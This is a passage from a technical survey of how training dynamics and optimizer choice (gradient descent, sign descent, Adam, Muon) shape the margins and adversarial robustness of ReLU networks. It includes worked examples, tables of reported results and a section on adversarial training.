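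Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the effect in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* and traced most of it to a failure of the attack. Projected gradient descent follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. After very long training, the probabilities of the wrong classes become too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds parts of this gradient to zero and the attack no longer has a useful direction to follow. The attack can therefore fail even if the decision boundary has not moved. When they rescaled the class scores before attacking, the ResNet18's accuracy fell to almost zero at an L-infinity distance of 0.06. For small fully connected networks on MNIST, training in 64-bit arithmetic removed the late rise in robustness entirely.

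They also ran plain stochastic gradient descent for 20 million steps, which is closer to the setting of the margin theorems than the Adam optimizer in their main experiments. Accuracy under attack did not rise with the squared loss, but it did with cross-entropy, at the same time as the rounding errors appeared. These errors do not explain Lyu and Li's gains, because their Carlini-Wagner attack compares class scores directly.

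The dispute is unresolved. Some of van den Beemt and colleagues' MNIST networks kept a little robustness under the stronger attacks, possibly because sudden spikes in the training loss had switched off many neurons. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports late gains in robustness under AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, in an MNIST network and two language models. The perturbation sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.03, all smaller than 0.06.

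Fahradyan and colleagues link the gains to a few hidden activations that grow far larger than the rest. When they set the four largest to zero in a small language model, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59 to 2 percent. Zeroing four random activations left it at 57 percent. But zeroing the largest four also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 percent.

### A robust limit that training approaches slowly

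In the two-neuron network from the first section, the boundary converges to 0, midway between the two training inputs, so the limiting network is as robust as possible. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that gradient descent moves the boundary there extremely slowly.

After a while, each neuron is active on only one of the two examples. Let $q_+ = w_1 + b_1$ be the output margin at $x = 1$ and $q_- = b_2 - w_2$ the output margin at $x = -1$. Each step of size $\eta$ adds $\tfrac{\eta}{2} e^{-q_+}$ to both $w_1$ and $b_1$. It also adds $\tfrac{\eta}{2} e^{-q_-}$ to $b_2$ and subtracts the same amount from $w_2$. The quantities

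$$r = w_1 - b_1 \quad \text{and} \quad s = w_2 + b_2$$

therefore never change again.

The formula for the boundary $x^*$ from the first section, with its numerator and denominator rewritten in these terms, is

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}, \qquad b_2 - b_1 = \frac{r + s}{2} + \frac{q_- - q_+}{2}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{r - s}{2} + \frac{q_- + q_+}{2}.$$

Each output margin $q$ grows by $\eta e^{-q}$ per step. For small steps, this gives

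$$q(t) \approx \ln\!\big(e^{q(0)} + \eta t\big).$$

The smaller output margin grows faster, so the difference $q_- - q_+$ goes to zero and the numerator of $x^*$ tends to the constant $(r+s)/2$. The denominator grows like $\ln t$, so the boundary approaches 0 only as $1/\ln t$, unless $r + s = 0$. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate for almost every starting point with an average loss below 0.5 and any fixed step size up to 0.5.

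Suppose training starts at $w_1 = 2.5$ and $w_2 = -0.5$ with zero biases and a step size of 0.05. The numerator then tends to 1, and the formulas above give the following values.

| Steps | Boundary | Input margin | Parameter margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.978 |
| $10^9$ | 0.052 | 0.948 | 0.995 |
| $10^{44}$ | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.9998 |

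With zero biases, the boundary starts in the best possible place, but training first moves it away. The second neuron starts with the smaller output margin, so its bias grows faster and shifts the boundary towards the positive example. Over the first 500 steps, the parameter margin quadruples while the input margin falls by 17 percent. Both margins then rise, but the parameter margin gets close to its maximum much sooner because its shortfall shrinks as $1/(\ln t)^2$.

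Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the centre requires a denominator of 100, which takes about $10^{44}$ steps. Halving the error would roughly square the number of steps. Convergence is slow because the gradient of the exponential loss almost vanishes once the output margins are large. The finite step size is not the cause, since gradient flow obeys the same formulas with $\eta t$ replaced by time.

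Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove a bound for finite times. If $w_1$ starts between 2.7 and 3, $w_2$ between $-0.5$ and 0, and the biases at zero, then after $7/\eta$ steps the boundary is always at least

$$\frac{1}{25 + 5\ln(1 + 4\eta t)}$$

from the centre. Under the standard random initialization they consider, only about 0.15 percent of starting points fall in this range.

Their simulations suggest that slow convergence is much more common than that. They ran 10,000 trials with random weights, zero biases and a step size of 0.05. Training succeeded in 2,368 of them, essentially the quarter in which both weights started with the right sign. In every successful trial the two output margins eventually agreed to within 0.001, usually within a few hundred thousand steps. After that, the growth of the denominator determined the speed of convergence. In about 10 percent of successful runs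 the numerator tends to at least 1, as in the example above. The median limit is about 0.38, and at that value reaching an error of 0.01 still takes roughly $10^{17}$ steps.

They argue, plausibly but without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because a large network may contain this small one. Larger learning rates can change the timescale completely. If a learning-rate schedule like Lyu and Li's brought the loss of the two-neuron network down to $10^{-882}$, the output margins would be about 2,030 and the boundary in the example would be 0.0005 from the centre. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that such large steps can overshoot in nonlinear networks and permanently switch off ReLU neurons.

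### Directions that gradients never reach

The weakness Melamed and colleagues found comes from components of the weights that don't change, however long training lasts. Their data lie in a linear subspace, with $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions outside it. Their network has $m$ hidden ReLU neurons, no biases, and output weights fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. The hidden weights start random, with variance $1/d$.

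Each gradient step adds only multiples of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so training doesn't change the part of its random initial weights orthogonal to the data subspace. That part has a squared length of about $\ell/d$.

These leftovers affect the output as soon as an attacker leaves the subspace. At an input that activates $k$ neurons, the gradient of the output with respect to the input has a component outside the subspace of length at least

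$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the neurons are active and 90 percent of the dimensions lie outside the subspace, this is 0.47.

A large gradient does not guarantee a successful attack, because ReLUs can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation $z$ explicitly. To flip a positive prediction, they sum the leftovers of all neurons with negative output weights, subtract those of all neurons with positive output weights, and scale the result. In high dimensions the leftovers are nearly perpendicular to each other, so moving along $z$ raises the pre-activation of every neuron with a negative output weight without raising that of any neuron with a positive one. To flip a negative prediction, the attacker moves in the opposite direction.

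If $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 d)$, this perturbation flips the prediction with high probability, and its length is at most

$$8\sqrt2\; |f(x)|\; \frac{m}{k'}\, \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ counts the active neurons whose output weights oppose the current prediction. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input in the subspace, so one attack works on all of them.

For example, a network might have 100 neurons and inputs of length 316 in 100,000 dimensions, 90,000 of which lie outside the subspace. If 25 of the active neurons oppose the prediction and the output is 1, the perturbation has length at most 48, about 15 percent of the input's length. The factor $8\sqrt2 \approx 11$ comes from slack in the proof, so the shortest attack may be much shorter.

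The bound is useful only if the outputs are small, which depends on how long the network is trained. The gradient of the logistic loss is exponentially small at large output margins. Melamed and colleagues point out that if the number of steps is at most polynomial in $d$, training effectively stops once the smallest output margin reaches order $(\log d)^2$. Inputs with entries of ordinary size have length of order $\sqrt d$, so in high dimensions the attack is short compared with the input.

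Unlimited training would remove the weakness. The weight components inside the subspace grow without limit while the leftover components outside it stay the same size, so the leftover share of each neuron's direction shrinks to zero, which is its value at any KKT point. But output margins grow only like $\ln t$, so raising the smallest one from 10 to 20 multiplies the training time by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000.

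Smaller initial weights move the decision boundary away from the data much faster. If the hidden weights start with standard deviation $\beta$, the gradient outside the subspace has length at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ with high probability. The usual choice is $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$. With $\beta = 1/(\sqrt2\, d)$, the gradient has length at most $1/\sqrt d$. If it stays about the same along the perturbation, changing the output by 1 would take a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$, which is about the length of the input.

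An L2 penalty on the weights has a similar effect. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies the leftovers by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and the gradient from the data does not restore them. For $d = 784$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the leftovers reach the same bound of $1/\sqrt d$ after about 37,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues reduced the first layer's initial weights by different factors in three-layer networks and attacked 200 points. One dataset came from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784 dimensions, and the other consisted of MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and attacks outside the data subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

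Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95 percent of the variance, and in MNIST, 153 of 784 do. The data still vary slightly in the remaining dimensions, so gradients can change the weights in those directions. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes trained networks whose measured boundary was close within certain subspaces but very far away outside them. Directions in which the data vary little are therefore not always the vulnerable ones.

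### What more training would fix

In both the two-neuron and subspace-data examples, an effect of the initial weights persists, and training reduces its influence only by making the other weights grow. For the nearly orthogonal data of Vardi and colleagues, however, the limit itself is not robust.

| Training data | Robustness in the limit | Why the boundary is close when training stops | Effect of smaller initial weights |
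|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite points, two neurons | Best possible | An initial imbalance between the neurons shifts it by an amount that shrinks as $1/\ln t$ | Reduce the shift |
| Data in a subspace | No weakness outside the subspace | Random weights remain outside the subspace | Reduce this weakness |
| Nearly orthogonal inputs | Poor | Training approaches a non-robust network | None on the bound, which covers every KKT point |

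In the two-neuron network, if the biases start at zero and the weights have the right signs, the numerator of $x^*$ tends to half the sum of the initial weights. Making the initial weights ten times smaller therefore makes this limit ten times smaller. Raising the learning rate as the loss falls helps with both kinds of leftover, as long as training remains stable. On nearly orthogonal data, raising the rate only brings the network to its non-robust limit sooner.

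One dataset can have both the second and the third problem. The 3,332 orthogonal inputs in the earlier example span only a third of their 10,000 dimensions, leaving 6,668 in which gradients never change the weights. That is enough for Melamed and colleagues' theorem to apply to a ten-neuron network of the kind they study. Longer training would gradually weaken attacks in those dimensions, but Vardi and colleagues' attack lies within the span of the data and would keep working. Measuring the distance to the boundary separately inside and outside the span would therefore show how much of a network's vulnerability comes from its initial weights.

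## Does the choice of optimizer decide which attacks a network resists?

For linear classifiers, the choice of optimizer decides which attacks the model resists best. Sign descent gives the most resistance to L1 attacks, gradient descent to L2 attacks, and coordinate descent to L-infinity attacks. In a ReLU network, each of these optimizers still increases a different parameter margin, but that margin gives a much weaker guarantee of robustness. In experiments, networks trained with different optimizers differ in robustness, but so far there is little evidence that the parameter margin is the reason.

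### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given Euclidean length. Steepest descent does the same for any norm on the weights:

$$\Delta\theta = \arg\min_{\|u\| \,\le\, \|\nabla R(\theta)\|_*} \nabla R(\theta) \cdot u.$$

The dual norm here only sets the length of the step. Suppose two weights have gradient $(3, -1)$. Gradient descent moves along $(-3, 1)$. Under the L1 norm, changing only the weight with the largest gradient in absolute value reduces the loss fastest, so the step is along $(-1, 0)$, which is coordinate descent. Under the L-infinity norm, moving the second weight as far as the first doesn't increase the norm of the step, so the step is along $(-1, 1)$. This is sign descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

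Each norm has its own parameter margin, which is the smallest output margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$ in that norm. The L1 parameter margin divides by the $L$th power of the sum of the absolute weights, and the L-infinity parameter margin divides by the $L$th power of the largest absolute weight. The names of these margins conflict across the literature. *Flavors of Margin* names margins after the dual norm, so its $\ell_1$ margin is the L-infinity parameter margin.

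*Flavors of Margin* proves that steepest descent with infinitely small steps never lowers the smoothed version of its own parameter margin once the exponential loss is below 1. It also proves the convergence, mentioned in an earlier section, to KKT points of the matching max-margin problem. The paper's first version did not prove this convergence for coordinate and sign descent, because their squared norms are not differentiable everywhere, but the revised version does.

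The proof of the first part is shorter than the Euclidean one. Let $s$ be the speed of the weights in the chosen norm. The definition of steepest descent gives $s = \|\nabla R\|_*$ and $-dR/dt = s^2$. The weight norm grows at a rate of at most $s$. Euler's theorem and the definition of the dual norm give

$$L\,R \log(1/R) \;\le\; -\theta \cdot \nabla R \;\le\; \|\theta\|\, s,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \tilde\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{s^2}{R \log(1/R)} - \frac{L s}{\|\theta\|} \;\ge\; \frac{L s}{\|\theta\|} - \frac{L s}{\|\theta\|} = 0.$$

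The argument applies only when the parameter margin is measured in the same norm that defines the optimizer's steps. Sign descent, whose steps are defined by the L-infinity norm, may therefore raise the L-infinity margin while lowering the Euclidean one.

### The linear case

A linear classifier $w \cdot x$ has order 1, so steepest descent raises the smallest value of $y_i\, w \cdot x_i / \|w\|$. As an earlier section showed, the distance from a point to the boundary is its output margin divided by the dual of the norm that measures the attack. Minimizing $\|w\|$ while keeping every output margin at least 1 therefore maximizes the input margin in the dual norm. Faghri and colleagues report that classifiers trained with coordinate descent resist L-infinity attacks and those trained with sign descent resist L1 attacks. This is because coordinate descent keeps the L1 norm of $w$ small, while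 sign descent keeps the largest weight small.

A simple check uses two training points, $(2, 1)$ labelled $+1$ and $(-2, -1)$ labelled $-1$. For both, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ points along $(2, 1)$, so an optimizer that starts from zero reaches its final direction in one step.

| Optimizer | Direction of $w$ | L1 input margin | L2 input margin | L-infinity input margin |
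|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | **3** | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.5 | **2.24** | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | **2** |

Gradient descent favoured these same three directions in the convolutional, fully connected and diagonal linear networks of the earlier section. Changing the optimizer can therefore have the same effect on a linear classifier as changing the architecture.

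### What survives in a two-layer ReLU network

Take a network with $k$ neurons,

$$f(\theta; x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

and scale its weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Its smallest output margin is then its L1 parameter margin. At any input, the gradient with respect to $x$ is the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the active neurons, so its L1 norm is at most

$$\sum_j |v_j|\, \|w_j\|_1 \;\le\; \Big( \sum_j |v_j| \Big) \Big( \sum_j \|w_j\|_1 \Big) \;\le\; \tfrac14.$$

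The last step holds because two nonnegative numbers whose sum is at most 1 have a product of at most $\tfrac14$. An L-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can therefore change the output by at most $\varepsilon/4$, so the L-infinity input margin is at least 4 times the L1 parameter margin.

For sign descent, we scale the weights so that the largest has absolute value 1. Each entry of the input gradient is a sum of at most $k$ terms $v_j w_{ji}$, none larger than 1 in absolute value. An L1 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $k\varepsilon$, so the L1 input margin is at least the L-infinity parameter margin divided by $k$.

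Like the earlier L2 guarantee, both inequalities hold in only one direction. An optimizer can still favor a network with a poor input margin, even when the margin is measured in the norm that the linear theory pairs with that optimizer. The dataset of 10,000 inputs $x_i = 100\,e_i$ shows this for coordinate descent. The smallest L1 weight norm a neuron can have after rescaling is $2\sqrt{|v_j|\,\|(w_j, b_j)\|_1}$, which gives the following values for the three networks compared before.

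| Network | L1 parameter margin | Guaranteed L-infinity distance | L-infinity input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $1.25 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Pointwise | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.02 |
| Isolating | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 50 |

No bias-free two-layer network has a larger L1 parameter margin on these data than the averaging network. With biases, a margin of 0.0021 is possible, but the network that reaches it also has an L-infinity input margin of only 0.01. The reason is that the L1 norm of a neuron's weights grows only as the square root of the neuron's output. A neuron that replaces 5,000 others needs only $\sqrt{5000} \approx 71$ times the L1 norm of one of them, so the L1 norm favours shared neurons even more strongly than the Euclidean norm does.

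Sign descent fares better on the same inputs. For width $k$, the largest L-infinity parameter margin without biases is $50k$, which guarantees an L1 input margin of 50, half the largest possible value. Its weak case is data with dense inputs. Start from the four perpendicular vectors

$$(-1, 1, 1, 1), \quad (1, -1, 1, 1), \quad (1, 1, -1, 1), \quad (1, 1, 1, -1).$$

Each positive example is one of these vectors written twice in a row, and each negative example is one of them followed by its negative. Half the neurons have output weight $1$ and input weight $1$ on all eight positions. The other half have output weight $-1$, with input weight $1$ on the first four positions and $-1$ on the last four.

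Every example then has an output margin of $2k$, the largest that a bias-free network of width $k$ can achieve with weights between $-1$ and 1. But if an attacker lowers one of the last four entries of a positive example by $\delta$, all the positive neurons fall by $\delta$ and all the negative ones rise by $\delta$. The output drops by $k\delta$, so the L1 input margin is only 2. An isolating network, with one neuron and a bias for each example, has an L1 input margin of 4.

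The gap widens with dimension. Nesting the pattern of the four vectors inside itself gives $n$ perpendicular vectors with $n$ entries each, for any $n$ that is a power of 4. The network with the largest L-infinity parameter margin has an L1 input margin of $\sqrt n$, while the best possible value is $n$. For $n = 4{,}096$, the two margins are 64 and 4,096. Training can also stop at a poor KKT point, but neither counterexample depends on this, because both use networks that maximize the relevant parameter margin.

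### Adam and Muon

Few people train networks with pure sign or coordinate descent. Adam, the most common optimizer for large models, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight in proportion to

$$-\frac{m}{\sqrt v + \epsilon}.$$

Adam's stability constant $\epsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly and is much larger than $\epsilon$, each coordinate of the update is close to $\pm 1$ times the learning rate, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, replaces the nonzero singular values of the averaged gradient matrix with 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm with momentum.

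*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that with $\epsilon = 0$, Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point of the max-margin problem whose norm is the largest absolute weight. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. People often use Muon for matrices and Adam for the other parameters. The combined norm is then the larger of the two, with the spectral norm multiplied by the ratio of Adam's base learning rate to Muon's.

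These results need stronger assumptions than the theorem on steepest descent. The weights must converge in direction to a network with a positive parameter margin, and the output must be continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLUs. The learning rate must also decay, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. For a network of order 2, it must decay faster than $1/\sqrt t$. The proof extends to ReLU networks if each neuron eventually stops switching on and off on the training examples, but this condition appeared to fail in the paper's MNIST experiments.

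Those experiments trained two-layer networks to separate even from odd digits on 2,048 images until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalized gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean parameter margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest L-infinity margins, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin. The order was the same for ReLU and squared ReLU units. The paper leaves the consequences for adversarial robustness open.

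Muon's parameter margin is measured in the spectral norm. If every layer of a fully connected ReLU network has a spectral norm of at most 1, the output cannot change faster than the input in L2, so the L2 input margin is at least the spectral parameter margin. On the inputs $100\,e_i$, the averaging and pointwise networks both have a spectral parameter margin of 1, but their Euclidean parameter margins differ by a factor of 71. Between these two networks, the Euclidean margin therefore favors averaging over using one neuron per example, while the spectral margin favors neither. Removing that preference does little for robustness by itself, since the networks' L2 input margins are only 1 and 1.41.

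### The dispute over Adam's constant

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2021 that Adam favours the same Euclidean parameter margin as gradient descent in homogeneous networks, but they kept $\epsilon$ positive. As the loss and gradients go to zero, a positive $\epsilon$ eventually dominates the denominator in Adam's update, so each step becomes proportional to the gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) set $\epsilon$ to zero and proved that for linear classifiers Adam maximizes the L-infinity parameter margin instead. Its experiments showed the same bias with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

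Adam can favor different parameter margins at different stages of training. *Flavors of Margin* reports that, on pairs of MNIST digits, Adam with default settings first raised the L-infinity parameter margin of a two-layer network, then lowered it and slowly began to raise the Euclidean one. The second phase appeared only once the loss was below $10^{-7}$, and most training runs stop before then.

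Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long each phase lasts for linear classifiers. With step sizes that shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, Adam's steps become proportional to the gradient after on the order of $(\log(1/\epsilon))^2$ steps. By then the weights have a norm of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so they must move a comparable distance to change direction noticeably. But the distance they move after that point grows only as the logarithm of the summed step sizes. If no classifier is optimal for both norms, getting close to the Euclidean optimum therefore takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. With step sizes that shrink as $1/t$, the number of steps is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

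The experiment used eight synthetic datasets, each with 64 points in 128 dimensions. At $\epsilon = 10^{-11}$, when Adam's steps differed from rescaled gradient steps by only about 6 percent, the Euclidean parameter margin still had to close 83 percent of the gap between the two optima, on average. In a linear classifier, one of these optima is the most resistant to L1 attacks and the other to L2 attacks, so an Adam-trained classifier keeps the robustness profile of sign descent long after its steps have stopped resembling sign descent.

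Batch size can also affect which margin an optimizer maximizes. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step and no stability constant, converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier. Sign descent with momentum keeps its L-infinity bias at any batch size.

### Do optimizers differ in measured robustness?

In the broadest comparison under ordinary training, *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks on seven datasets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and RMSProp, which resembles Adam but doesn't average the gradient itself. For each optimizer they tried many learning rates and kept the network with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy on clean images was similar across optimizers, but SGD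 gave the most robust networks on every dataset. The robust accuracies below are averages over Gaussian noise, L2 attacks and L-infinity attacks. The Lipschitz bounds are products of layer-by-layer constants.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy: SGD | Adam | RMSProp | Lipschitz bound: SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 |
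| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Caltech101 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% | 18.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 |

Networks trained with SGD also have the smallest Lipschitz bound on all seven datasets, but the differences in the bound do not match the differences in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the bounds are within 4 percent of each other, while robust accuracy differs by 8 to 10 percentage points. Such bounds can be very loose, and an input's distance to the decision boundary also depends on the output margin.

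Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the frequencies in the images. Removing much of the high-frequency content from the training images barely changed test accuracy, so a network's response to those frequencies is largely unconstrained. Noise at the lowest frequencies hurt all the networks about equally, while noise at higher frequencies hurt those trained with Adam and RMSProp more.

A three-pixel example shows how sign descent can create this sensitivity. If the data have no component along the pattern $(1, -2, 1)$, the gradient has none either; it might be $(3, 1, -1)$, for example. But the gradient's signs, $(1, 1, -1)$, do have a component along that pattern, so sign descent adds weight in a direction absent from the data. Gradient descent leaves the weight in that direction at its initial value. In a linear regression with three inputs, Ma and colleagues predicted that the expected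 squared error under an L2 attack would be 1.04 to 1.15 times as large for sign descent as for gradient descent, and measured a ratio of 1.146.

This explanation does not involve the parameter margin, and the regression uses the squared loss, to which the margin theorems do not apply. The results are compatible with the linear margin theory, in which sign descent increases L1 robustness but reduces L2 robustness. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that Adam should resist L1 attacks better than SGD, but the comparison did not include L1 attacks among its three perturbations.

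*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2019) analyses a linear regression in which the first feature equals the label and many others occur in only one training example each. Adaptive methods such as Adam give every feature they use a weight of the same size. With these methods, the distance from a correctly classified test point to the decision boundary shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in L2 and $1/n$ in L-infinity, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With SGD, the distance approaches 1 in L2 and $\tfrac14$ in L-infinity as $n$ grows.

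Khoury finds it surprising that the adaptive solution, whose largest weight is small, resists L-infinity attacks so poorly. Duality explains this, because keeping the largest weight small protects against L1 attacks. On the training examples, the adaptive solution's L1 input margin is 4, while SGD's approaches 1. However, the adaptive solution labels every new example positive, so its L1 robustness has little practical value.

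In Khoury's experiments with neural networks, the ranking of optimizers by robustness depended on the dataset and the attack. The scores are accuracies averaged over a range of attack sizes. On MNIST, RMSProp did best under L-infinity attacks (0.33, compared with 0.22 for SGD), while SGD did best under L2 attacks (0.49, compared with 0.41 for RMSProp). The L-infinity result is the opposite of what the linear theory would predict for RMSProp, which resembles sign descent. On CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum was the most robust under L-infinity attacks and the least robust under L2 attacks, but the differences were small. Khoury chose learning rates for robustness and Ma and colleagues chose them for accuracy, which may explain part of the disagreement between their results.

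Adam can also produce the more robust boundary. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) study two-layer ReLU networks on data with one negative cluster and two positive ones. They prove that gradient flow uses only the first input dimension and learns a straight boundary, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses both informative dimensions and learns a bent one. For the cluster positions in their main illustration, the L2 distance to the nearest cluster centre is 0.225 from the straight boundary and 0.308 from the bent one. The proof uses a loss that is linear in the output, so the difference comes from the features the neurons learn rather than from a late rise in parameter margin.

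*Flavors of Margin* tried to separate the effects of early training from those of late margin growth in an experiment that measured test accuracy, not robustness. A small, sparse network generated the labels, and coordinate descent often learned them well. But training with gradient descent until it fitted the data, and then switching to coordinate descent, helped only slightly. Repeating this switch and then attacking the network in several norms would test whether late growth in the parameter margin affects robustness.

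There is little evidence on how well networks resist adversarial attacks after ordinary training with Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that image and language models trained with Muon handled corrupted inputs, such as noisy or blurred images, better than models trained with Adam or SGD. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden layers also had larger output margins for Muon than for Adam or SGD at nearly every layer. However, output margins don't measure distances in input space, and the corruptions are not worst-case perturbations. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does use worst-case attacks, but its models are also trained on such attacks.

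*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) tests L2 attacks on two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks that both have 45 percent accuracy on clean images. The one trained with Muon had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with a variant of Adam had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon network kept much more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. But its training also capped the spectral norms of its weight matrices, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the optimizer.

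## What changes when the input margin is trained directly?

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify training examples correctly under perturbations up to a chosen size. If the network does this for every training example, its input margin is at least that size. Training still favours small weights, but only among networks that withstand these perturbations. The constraint covers only the training examples, and for deep networks we can check it only by searching for perturbations that violate it, which the search may miss.

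### A constraint on the input margin

Ordinary training lowers the loss at each training input $x_i$. Adversarial training lowers it at the worst point within a radius $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$, in a chosen norm. Define the *robust output margin* of an example as its smallest output margin within that radius:

$$q_i^{\varepsilon}(\theta) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y_i f(\theta; x_i + \delta).$$

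Under the exponential loss, the new objective is

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) = \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} e^{-y_i f(\theta; x_i + \delta)} = \sum_i e^{-q_i^{\varepsilon}(\theta)}.$$

Once $R_\varepsilon$ falls below 1, every robust output margin is positive, so no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ or less can change the prediction on a training example. The parameter margin alone cannot guarantee this for an $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance. On the earlier dataset of 10,000 inputs $x_i = 100\,e_i$, even the largest parameter margin of a two-layer network guarantees an L2 distance of only 0.82 from each input to the decision boundary.

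The bias towards small weights remains because the robust output margin is also homogeneous. Multiplying the weights by $c$ multiplies the output at every point within the radius by $c^L$, so it also multiplies the minimum by $c^L$. If its technical conditions hold, Lyu and Li's argument still applies, and gradient flow on $R_\varepsilon$ tends to raise the smallest robust output margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, which can be called the robust parameter margin.

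Lv and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding convergence result. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, restate it for worst-case perturbations. The network must be homogeneous and locally Lipschitz in its weights, and the adversarial loss must go to zero. The perturbation of each training point must also be scale invariant, meaning that it stays the same when all the weights grow by a common factor. Gradient flow then converges in direction to a KKT point of

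$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12 \|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y_i f(\theta; x_i + \delta) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

Lv and Zhu's result also covers perturbations from three standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input, the fast gradient method (FGM) steps along the gradient itself, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. Rescaling the weights of a homogeneous network multiplies this gradient by a positive number, so its direction and signs do not change. However, these attacks may not reach the worst point within the radius. The constraint then applies only to the point the attack produces, and the limiting network's input margin can be smaller than $\varepsilon$.

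With exact worst-case perturbations, every KKT point has an input margin above $\varepsilon$, because it must satisfy the constraints. A poor KKT point may still have much larger weights than necessary. But if $\varepsilon$ exceeds the length of the short adversarial perturbations that Vardi and colleagues found at every KKT point of the ordinary problem, a KKT point here cannot have them.

### The preference for shared neurons remains

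The 10,000 inputs show how the constraint and the weight norm interact. The table compares five networks from the earlier section with a new network of 1,250 neurons. Each neuron in the new network serves eight inputs of one class, with a weight of 0.0105 on their eight positions and a bias of −0.047. The table's values follow from the definitions, with an L2 training radius of 10.

| Network | Parameter margin | L2 input margin | Robust parameter margin |
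|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.354 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Pointwise | 0.005 | 1.41 | −0.03 |
| Groups of eight | 0.0072 | 14.3 | 0.0035 |
| One neuron per input, kink at 1 | 0.0035 | 19.8 | 0.0026 |
| One neuron per input, kink at 25 | 0.00015 | 70.7 | 0.00013 |
| Isolating | 0.00005 | 50 | 0.00004 |

The first two networks cannot meet the constraint, however their weights are rescaled. Among the other four, the one with the largest robust parameter margin has the smallest input margin. It still reduces its weight norm by sharing neurons, but sharing a neuron among $s$ inputs limits the input margin to $70.7/\sqrt s$, so a radius of 10 rules out groups of 50 or more. Adversarial training therefore ensures an input margin of at least the chosen radius, but minimising the weight norm may produce a network whose margin is only modestly larger.

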